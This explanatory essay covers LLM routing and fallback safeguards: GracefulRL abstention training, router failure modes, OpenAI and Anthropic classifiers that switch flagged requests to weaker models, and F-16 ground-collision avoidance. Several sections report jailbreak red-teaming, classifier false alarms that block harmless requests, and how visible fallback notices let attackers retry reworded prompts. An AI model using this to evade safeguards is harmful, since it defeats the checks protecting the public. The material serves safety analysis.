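A router can avoid using too little computation on some problems by using too much on others. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) compared a simple rule, based on each problem's tier, with a router built on the language model gpt-oss-120b. The rule chose a method that used too little computation for 27.4% of problems and one that used too much for 12.5%. The router reduced the first figure to 18.0% but raised the second to 33.3%. It solved 73.8% of the problems, compared with 65.0% for the rule, and used about two and a half times as much computation.

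In the extreme case, a router stops distinguishing between requests. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) trained routers on data in which the smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time, and they learned to choose it almost every time. Their accuracy was also 79.3%, and removing features of the requests did not change it. On medical exam questions, the router was right on 39.2%, while at least one available model was right on about 83%.

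Other routers fail in the opposite direction. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports Lai and Ye's finding that some routers choose the most expensive model far too often as the budget grows. These routers predict a score for each model, and when the scores are nearly tied, small errors determine the choice. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) tested training a router on how well models do on groups of similar questions instead of on single results, which are noisy. The router trained this way outperformed the others in tests of mathematics, programming and inference.

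A language model can also act as its own selector by deciding whether to attempt a task or choose a safe alternative, such as admitting that it does not know. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages the safe alternative. If success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, an attempt with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than an honest admission.

The obvious correction is to give the fallback a reward $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.4$, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. Arora, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), using a maze where an agent could search for the goal or walk to a safe square nearby. Two standard training algorithms soon produced agents that always walked to the safe square. When they varied $c$ for one of the algorithms, the agent almost never used the safe square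 at $c = 0.1$, made limited progress at 0.2, and always used the safe square at every value they tried from 0.3 up.

The collapse happens because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so the safe square earns it more at first. As it learns to prefer the safe square, it makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from. The standard objective for a task is

$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient of $J$, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the model, shrinks toward zero as any one of these probabilities approaches 1. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

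$$J' = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1 - p_E)$$

The logarithm of $p_S$ falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the pressure to succeed remains strong. Suppose a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time, and fails 1% of the time, with $c = 0.4$. If a softmax function turns one adjustable score per outcome into these probabilities, the derivative with respect to the score for success is 0.006 under the standard objective and 0.59 under the new one. In practice, the algorithm estimates these quantities from a limited number of attempts, so it cannot reinforce a success that never occurs in those attempts.

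The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and each prompt instructed it to be more or less cautious. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model was already failing most problems, so it mainly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. These figures imply that at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

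Caution also improved success in Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a mine. The fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board. Each model played 500 new puzzles.

| Training method | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.25$ | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.5$ | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.75$ | 73.6% | 5.6% |
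| Standard algorithm, $c = 0.5$ | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward for fallback, the model hit mines much more often near the end of the game, when gambling was its only remaining chance of a reward. The standard algorithm's zero error rate means little because its model never finished a board.

GracefulRL does not eliminate long shots. Suppose an attempt at some task succeeds with a fixed probability $q$ that is greater than zero but less than $c$. The standard objective is highest when the model never attempts the task, but GracefulRL's objective is highest when the model attempts it a fraction $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time. Its error rate on the task is then $1-c$, however small $q$ is. With $c = 0.8$, the error rate would be 20%, which is too high if an error could delete a database. The error rate on AIME was lower, possibly because the model never solved the hardest problems during training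 and so had no successes to reinforce.

Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and their fallbacks were harmless by design. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than before. In a vehicle, repeatedly switching between a method and its fallback can itself cause instability.

### Passing a test by luck

Before using a router, a company may require it to stay below an error limit and to answer some minimum share of requests. If several candidates pass, the company will naturally choose the cheapest, which has often passed only narrowly and sometimes only by luck. Suppose the limit is 30% and ten candidates each have a true error rate of 31%. In a test on 200 requests, each has about a 40% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

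Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured this effect on 19 types of task from RouterBench. They built candidate routers on 20% of the data, tested them on another 20%, and used the rest to evaluate the chosen router on new requests. The cheapest router that passed the test violated the requirements on new requests 32.2% of the time. When it did, it missed a requirement by 3.2 percentage points on average. In more than half of the violations, the router missed only the minimum share of requests it had to answer, because it declined too many.

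Requiring a margin solved most of the problem. A rule that allowed for statistical uncertainty plus a five-point margin reduced violations to 0.73% of deployments. It found an acceptable router in 85.8% of cases, compared with 91.8% for the original rule, and the routers it chose cost more to run. A plain ten-point margin worked almost as well, reducing violations to 1.8% of deployments and finding an acceptable router in 86.3% of cases. The requirements concerned answer quality, and the new requests came from the same datasets, so the results do not show how large a margin a company would need against harm or distribution shift.

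### Treating every error as equally bad

A router that minimizes its average error rate counts every error equally, however much damage it would do. Many routers combine the error rate and the price into a single score, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* points out that such a score cannot distinguish an expensive but safe mistake from a cheap and wrong answer.

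*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way to include the severity of failures in routing decisions. It compares a request to rewrite a meeting note with a request to carry out an action on a customer's account. If a stronger model lowers the chance of failure from 3% to 1% on either request and costs five cents more, using it is worthwhile only when a failure would cost more than $2.50. A router that uses only the error rate treats the two requests alike, although a badly written note may cost almost nothing and a wrongful account action may cost hundreds of dollars.

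RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. For a whole system, it is

$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\Big(C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k\Big)$$

Here $U$ is the value of correctly completed requests, and the three costs are for running models, repeating failed attempts and paying human reviewers. Failures of type $k$ occur with probability $p_k$ and do damage $L_k$, and $\lambda$ converts costs into the same units as value. The sum excludes harms that have no defensible price, such as a severe clinical error. The probability of each such harm has a fixed limit, $p_k \le \epsilon_k$, which the system must meet however useful it is otherwise.

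Abbas and colleagues argue for subtracting costs from value instead of dividing value by costs, because a ratio favors systems that do very little cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that answers 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request has a ratio of 20, and one that answers 90% correctly at ten cents per request has a ratio of 9. Subtracting costs gives net values of 19 cents and 80 cents per request, which ranks the more useful system first.

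The paper describes itself as conceptual and offers arguments and invented examples but no experiment. Its limits on severe harm would be hard to check, because certifying that a harm is rare takes a very large number of test cases. Abbas and her coauthors want the limits to hold separately for every affected group, which would multiply the number of cases needed. They also want outsiders to help set the limits and the damage figures, since a company that sets them alone can make its system look acceptable.

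Few experiments so far have examined the severity of wrong answers. *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026) considers severity separately from difficulty, and notes that earlier work on routing had not done so. But a wrong answer from a product recommender loses a sale, so the paper provides little evidence about physical harm or misuse.

### Failures and remedies

Users can also deliberately influence some routers' choices. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that recognized known attempts to do this with over 99% accuracy.

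| Failure | Visible sign | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by topic or price instead of danger | The less protected model receives most harmful requests | Predicting harm directly, which works mainly on familiar kinds of request |
| Replacing a correct default | Correct answers become wrong after the selector intervenes | A margin and an uncertainty ceiling, which still let through 4.0% to 12.9% |
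| Taking long shots instead of falling back | Errors rise when success becomes unlikely | GracefulRL, which cut errors on AIME from 79.1% to 8.9% |
| Always falling back | Errors and successes both disappear | GracefulRL, which avoided the collapse in three kinds of task |
| Ignoring the request | Removing its features does not change the router's accuracy | Training on groups of similar questions |
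| Passing a test by luck | The router breaks its limits on new requests | A safety margin, which cut violations from 32.2% to 0.7% |
| Ignoring severity | Average error falls while severe errors do not | None for severe harm; RADE is untested |
| Deliberate steering | The choice of model changes although the task has not | Detection, tested on known methods |

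## Records from deployed language-model services

OpenAI and Anthropic both run services that switch between language models, and have used switching for safety as well as for quality or speed. The companies have documented what triggers a switch and sometimes how often it happens, but much less about whether switching prevents harm.

### The GPT-5 router and safety routing

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router selected a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as a request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness.

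None of those signals measures danger. The reasoning model was the one OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so sending it complex requests meant sending it complex dangerous ones too. OpenAI relied on separate safeguards for those.

In September 2025 OpenAI added safety routing to ChatGPT. When a conversation turned to a sensitive subject, such as acute distress, ChatGPT could switch to a model that OpenAI expected to respond more carefully. Users complained that ChatGPT replaced the model they had picked without telling them. Like the sidewalk robot's full model, this fallback is meant to handle the dangerous case better than the usual method does.

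OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how hard it is to measure harm in cases of this kind. In tests on difficult conversations about mental health, the new fast model did slightly worse than the October version of its predecessor. It did slightly better in early trials with real users, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that result because undesired responses were extremely rare and the trials were fairly small. OpenAI planned to keep measuring after launch and mentioned routing to "specific safer models" as one possible response to a problem.

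Suppose undesired responses occur in one conversation in 10,000 and a safety router halves that rate. A trial with 100,000 conversations in each group would produce about 10 undesired responses without the router and 5 with it. Even if the router had no effect, 15 such responses would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. OpenAI's published comparison is between versions of a model, so it does not isolate the effect of routing.

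OpenAI has since shifted part of the choice to the models and the users. GPT-5.1 Instant could determine when to reason before answering, although an automatic mode still routed each request to one of the two GPT-5.1 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers could set the amount of effort with a slider from August 2026.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards

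Switching to a weaker model appears in OpenAI's documents in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, because the company could not rule out that it might automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether a request or response concerns cybersecurity. If so, a slower reasoning model decides whether it is harmful or "dual-use" (useful to both defenders and attackers). OpenAI uses the results to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models, track suspicious accounts, and investigate possible attackers.

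OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples that cybersecurity experts labeled by hand.

| Reasoning model's performance | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous examples caught | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Dangerous examples missed | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Flagged examples that were dangerous | 37.1% | 24.1% |
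| Flagged examples that were false alarms | 62.9% | 75.9% |

The test set included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, as well as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor should therefore miss fewer dangerous prompts in ordinary traffic, but false alarms could make up an even larger share of its flags there. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches every dangerous prompt but wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

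OpenAI also hired red-teamers to act as attackers. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six dangerous requests in the test, and 14 jailbreaks that worked on most of them. Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor failed to flag and found 132 confirmed examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests.

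OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the monitor was only one of several layers of protection, and said it would fix the gaps. The red-teaming shows that skilled people can defeat the selector, but it doesn't measure how often the selector misses hazards in use.

A selector that sees only the request cannot avoid some mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be a programmer who wants to repair the code or an attacker who is lying about owning it. Shihab and colleagues' bound on routers applies here, since no selector can distinguish two cases that look identical to it. OpenAI therefore also uses information about the user, and requires people who often need high-risk functions to verify their identity to keep access.

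With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI holds requests flagged as suspicious in its programming tool Codex for an additional check. The user may retry a held request on Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. After many risky requests in cybersecurity or biology, the checks can temporarily apply to everything the user sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Luna does not use these checks, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models as highly capable in both fields. Retrying on Luna saves time, and OpenAI does not present it as a way to reduce misuse.

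OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, describes a switch to stricter behavior within the same model. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The overview does not mention switching to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that developers who use its specialist cybersecurity models through its programming interface (API) can receive an error message or temporarily lose access after suspicious activity.

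### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic made switching to a weaker model central to a product. On June 9, 2026, it released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations, with some safeguards removed. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was much better for the user than a refusal.

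At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure does not give the share of requests that fell back. If every session had one request, a 5% session rate would mean that one request in 20 fell back. If every session had 100 requests, each with the same independent chance of setting off a classifier, it would mean that about one request in 2,000 fell back.

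Most of the fallbacks were probably false alarms, although the fallback rate is not itself a false-alarm rate. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and 4% of sessions fall back. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, only one in 400 fallbacks is malicious. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner and that they would catch harmless requests.

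Anthropic also published several tests of the classifiers' resistance to attack:

- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. Fable 5 complied with none, whether or not a request used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
- Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a program that rewards people for finding weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak.
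- The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

These results are better than OpenAI's from February, but the two sets of tests used different requests, testers and rules, so the comparison does not show which company has better safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers them. Even perfect classifiers would leave the risk that Opus 4.8 poses. Offering the public only Opus 4.8 would therefore have been at least as safe against misuse, just as the sidewalk robot slides least when it always uses the full model. Switching lets users have the stronger model for everything else. It counts as a reduction in harm if the alternative was releasing the new model without safeguards, but not if the alternative was giving everyone the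 older model.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had a fourth safeguard, which worked differently from the other three and applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), drew attention to the system card passage that described this safeguard.

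The fallback for these requests was, in effect, a deliberately weakened version of Fable 5 that would still answer, without telling the user it had been weakened. According to the system card, Anthropic could weaken the model by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or applying a small set of additional trained weights. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

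After widespread objections, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch and apologized. Requests covered by the policy would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can cover fewer requests, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

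The explanation is right that telling users about a switch has a drawback. Suppose a reworded request has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker who sees a notice after every failure can keep trying, and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Without notices, the attacker may not be able to tell which answers came from the full-strength model.

Honest users cannot tell when a switch has happened either, so they cannot complain about it. A programmer who gets bad advice because of a false alarm may blame the model or follow the advice. The company would have to find its mistakes without help from users, so an estimate such as 0.03% of traffic would be hard for outsiders to check.

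### The suspension in June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both new models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

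Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

The classifiers failed in the sense that they had let through requests of a kind Anthropic intended to block. But switching reduces harm only by the difference between what the two models do with a request. If Opus 4.8 would have given the same help, sending it the requests would have changed nothing, unless its own safeguards had stopped them. In the harm identity, $\bar\Delta$ would be close to zero for these cases. Counting the requests that get past a classifier can therefore greatly overstate the harm, and counting the requests it catches can overstate the benefit.

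Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, though the post gives no figure for the increase. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

The false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then gets answers only to requests in the margin. Anthropic classifies the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as this minor kind, as opposed to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behavior, or universal ones, which unlock a wide range.

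Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion because weaker, widely available models could do the same work.

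### Fewer biology fallbacks

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every question about biology to the weaker model, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic did not yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

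An 85% cut in biology fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 fallbacks involved a dangerous request. A more accurate classifier might stop flagging 850 harmless requests and still flag all 10 dangerous ones. A classifier that dropped 85% of its flags at random would flag only about one or two of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. This check and the retraining make it more likely that the classifier got better at distinguishing hazards from harmless requests than that it merely became more permissive. But the announcement doesn't include a missed-hazard rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether the drop in false alarms came with more missed hazards.

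### The arrangement in December 2026

Anthropic now applies different rules to different models and topics. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Dual-use biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Advanced AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
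|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 4.8 | No switch | Blocked |

The fallback rules depend on each model's abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 of long research projects that could lead to serious risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it received classifiers similar to Fable 5's and now needs a fallback model. Attempts to extract a model's reasoning are not sent to a fallback model, although at launch, requests that the classifiers flagged as distillation went to Opus 4.8.

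The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages, files and stored memories, so text that the user did not write can trigger a switch. This is useful when a harmful instruction is hidden in a file, but harmless background material can also move a conversation to the weaker model.

Anthropic's apps automatically switch to a weaker model after a block. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The apps show which model answered. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original request is still part of the conversation.

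The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The user can then reword it and try again. People with legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology can apply to verification programs that relax some restrictions.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, by default, the API returns a refusal, usually with the category that caused it, rather than switching models automatically. Developers can request Anthropic's recommended fallback for each category or name up to three models, which the API tries in order. If they all decline, the API returns the last refusal. If a fallback model is overloaded, the API does not try it and returns the previous refusal. An outage therefore leaves honest users without an answer without giving malicious users access to the stronger model.

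When a developer has turned on fallbacks, the API keeps a record of a switch for about an hour and normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. The rule acts like a dwell time that applies only to the fallback, so it should also reduce switching back and forth.

A classifier can also fire while the model is answering. If the answer is being streamed to the user, the fallback model continues from the text so far, but it does not receive the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. This matters little for a chemistry question, but an agent halfway through a long programming task might lose the reasons for its earlier steps. Anthropic's instructions do not include a failure rate for these handovers.

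Anthropic's billing rules indirectly suggest where its classifiers raise more false alarms. When a classifier blocks a request before any answer, Anthropic charges for the request if it concerns biology, AI development or extracting reasoning, because its measured false-alarm rates are lowest in those areas. It does not charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, so the false-alarm rate must be higher there. Anthropic also tells users of its Fable models to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity.

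### Harm before and after a switch

A blocked request is at best a lost opportunity to do harm, so counting blocked requests doesn't show how much harm a fallback prevents. That would require knowing what flagged users would have done with the stronger model's answer. Most would have done nothing harmful. A few might have failed to do harm even with the answer, or might have found the same help elsewhere, perhaps from a downloadable model with no classifier screening requests.

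Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, which gives Anthropic an unusual opportunity to compare misuse of the two. The comparison would not isolate the effect of switching, because Anthropic chose Mythos 5's users because it trusted them, so they should misuse it less even if the safeguards made no difference.

Companies could learn more about missed hazards from the records they keep. Anthropic stores all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms. Its staff could examine a random sample of requests that no classifier flagged and estimate how many were dangerous. Dangerous requests are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one unflagged request in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

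Weaker answers can also do harm. Before the August update, a person who asked Fable 5 about a laboratory result would often have received an answer from a less capable model. If that model made one more serious mistake per 1,000 medical questions, a million such fallbacks would lead to 1,000 more serious mistakes. A programmer whose request falls back may fail to find a flaw that an attacker later exploits. In their announcements, the companies report how often their classifiers fire and how well those classifiers resist attack, but give no figures for the harm from weaker answers.

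### The influence of portfolio theory

OpenAI's description of the GPT-5 router and Anthropic's descriptions of its fallback mention neither algorithm portfolios nor algorithm selection. The GPT-5.1 addendum's only reference is to a jailbreak benchmark. Anthropic presents Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of those it ran on earlier models, and also cites "defense in depth", the principle of combining several imperfect protections. OpenAI modeled its cybersecurity monitor on the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product.

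Product documents cite little research, so a missing citation is weak evidence about what the engineers had read. Still, the stated origins of the misuse safeguards are in content filtering and computer security. The influence of algorithm portfolios is much clearer in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's planner, since they named portfolios as their inspiration.

The GPT-5 router nevertheless closely fits Rice's model of algorithm selection. In his terms, the requests are problems, the language models are algorithms, and the signals from the conversation are features. OpenAI measures performance by preference and correctness, and the router is meant to pick the model that will do best on each request. Amazon's commercial routers, which Kassem and colleagues tested, address the same problem. Academic benchmarks for routing also use the two baselines from algorithm selection, which are the best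 single option overall and the best option for each case. This need not mean that one field borrowed from the other, because anyone who evaluates a selector is likely to compare it with the options it chooses from.

OpenAI's safety routing for sensitive conversations has the same structure, with performance measured by how carefully the model treats the user. A misuse fallback has a different structure. Anthropic sends a virology question to Opus 5 because that model can do less with it, so most honest users get the model in the portfolio that is known to be worse for them.

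One can still write the decision as a problem of choosing the best model if the measure includes damage to other people. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the classifier can see. Let $G$ be the additional benefit that an honest user gets from the stronger model, and $D$ the additional damage that a malicious user could do with it. Switching to the weaker model is worthwhile if

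$$\pi D > (1-\pi)\,G$$

If $D$ is 10,000 times as large as $G$, the selector should switch whenever the chance of malice exceeds about 0.01%. Almost every flag will then be a false alarm. This is the reasoning behind a wide safety margin. If the weaker model helps an attacker just as much, $D$ is zero and switching achieves nothing. This was roughly the case for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

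The formula also shows why an ordinary portfolio and a misuse fallback need different members. Improving one member of an ordinary portfolio can only raise the best result available for each case, whereas making a misuse fallback better at biology reduces both $G$ and $D$, and past some point makes the fallback too dangerous to use. Opus 5.5 reached that point for dual-use biology, so Anthropic relies on the less capable Opus 5. As models improve, the company has to keep older ones running or deliberately build weaker ones.

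Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which maximizes performance within a limit on risk, is a closer match than the portfolio theory of the 1990s. Anthropic appears to do something similar for each topic, choosing a capable model whose abilities in that area it considers acceptable. Its documents describe this as matching safeguards to a model's capability and give no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

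Standard theory also does not cover users who reword a request after a fallback and try again. This changes $\pi$ for the next request, because a tenth attempt at the same dangerous question is more suspicious than a first. A selector that judges each request separately would miss that information, but OpenAI's checks on whole accounts use it, and Anthropic can use it through its stored records of attacks that span many requests.

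## Case reports from vehicles and aircraft

Investigators of vehicle and aircraft incidents can use recorded data to reconstruct what the machine detected and did, and it is sometimes clear what would have happened if it had not switched. A language-model company can rarely tell what a flagged user would have done with the stronger model's answer. The three cases here show a fallback that worked, a wrong choice between two fallbacks, and a fallback that too many machines needed at once.

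### An automatic pull-up on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

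Auto GCAS has a single fallback, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), so it only has to decide when to use it. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe the calculation, which the system repeats throughout the flight:

1. GPS and a digital terrain map locate the aircraft relative to the ground.
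2. The program scans the map ahead of the aircraft in a fan shape that bends into any turn, and keeps the highest point in each strip.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
4. If any part of that path touches the terrain, the flight computer starts the recovery.

The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. As in the Simplex architecture, the selector checks whether the fallback would still work. Here, the main controller is the pilot.

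A fixed minimum height would be a much worse trigger. At 400 knots, a steady 5 g pull-up loses about 1,000 feet from a 45-degree dive but only about 50 feet from a 10-degree one, not counting the time it takes to roll. A trigger set for the steep dive would keep interrupting low-level flight, and one set for the shallow dive would come far too late in a steep one. (The F-22 program chose a preset height anyway, as Air Force Magazine reported in 2016.)

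### Keeping false alarms down

Engineers had already put six different warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the Auto GCAS program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had named excessive warnings as the technology's main limitation.

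The designers of Auto GCAS measured how long pilots would wait before pulling up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes test flights in which pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. According to Burns, they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and one who has not is unlikely to do so in time.

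Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: the system must not cause an accident, must not interfere with the mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. If a recovery might be dangerous, the system stays inactive. The FAA VAIL Project, which describes a similar design, gives the example of a system that cannot verify its orientation sensors and so might pull the aircraft into the ground. The designers accepted some missed hazards to reduce harmful or annoying interventions. Even so, Lyons and colleagues report that the system was intended to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. According to Air Combat Command, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure.

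Some false alarms remained. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, counted three in 1,000 hours of flying by one squadron. Pilots also complained early on about recoveries during strafing, when they dive toward a target on the ground.

Even a rate this low can produce far more false alarms than saves. If 600 aircraft each fly 300 hours a year, or 180,000 hours in total, the squadron's rate would produce about 540 unnecessary recoveries a year, whereas the system has made only about one save a year. Three events in one squadron are weak evidence about the whole fleet, but false alarms would still outnumber saves even if the true rate were many times lower. Pilots can tolerate this because an unnecessary recovery usually lasts only a few seconds.

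### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system of that name with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel is buying the system. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) had already given the same figures. Either there have been no further saves since 2023 or the public count is out of date.

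These saves are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the system intervenes so late. The student in Arizona was unconscious when the recovery began. When a pilot is awake, somebody has to judge whether the pilot would have pulled up in the remaining fraction of a second. If so, the recovery was a false alarm.

The count excludes crashes that the system failed to prevent and any extra risks that pilots took because they relied on it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might take such risks. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other before a recovery, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The count therefore shows that the switch can save lives, but not how much it has lowered the accident rate. The natural comparison is with a pilot who has no such system, since nobody could fly a mission using only the pull-up.

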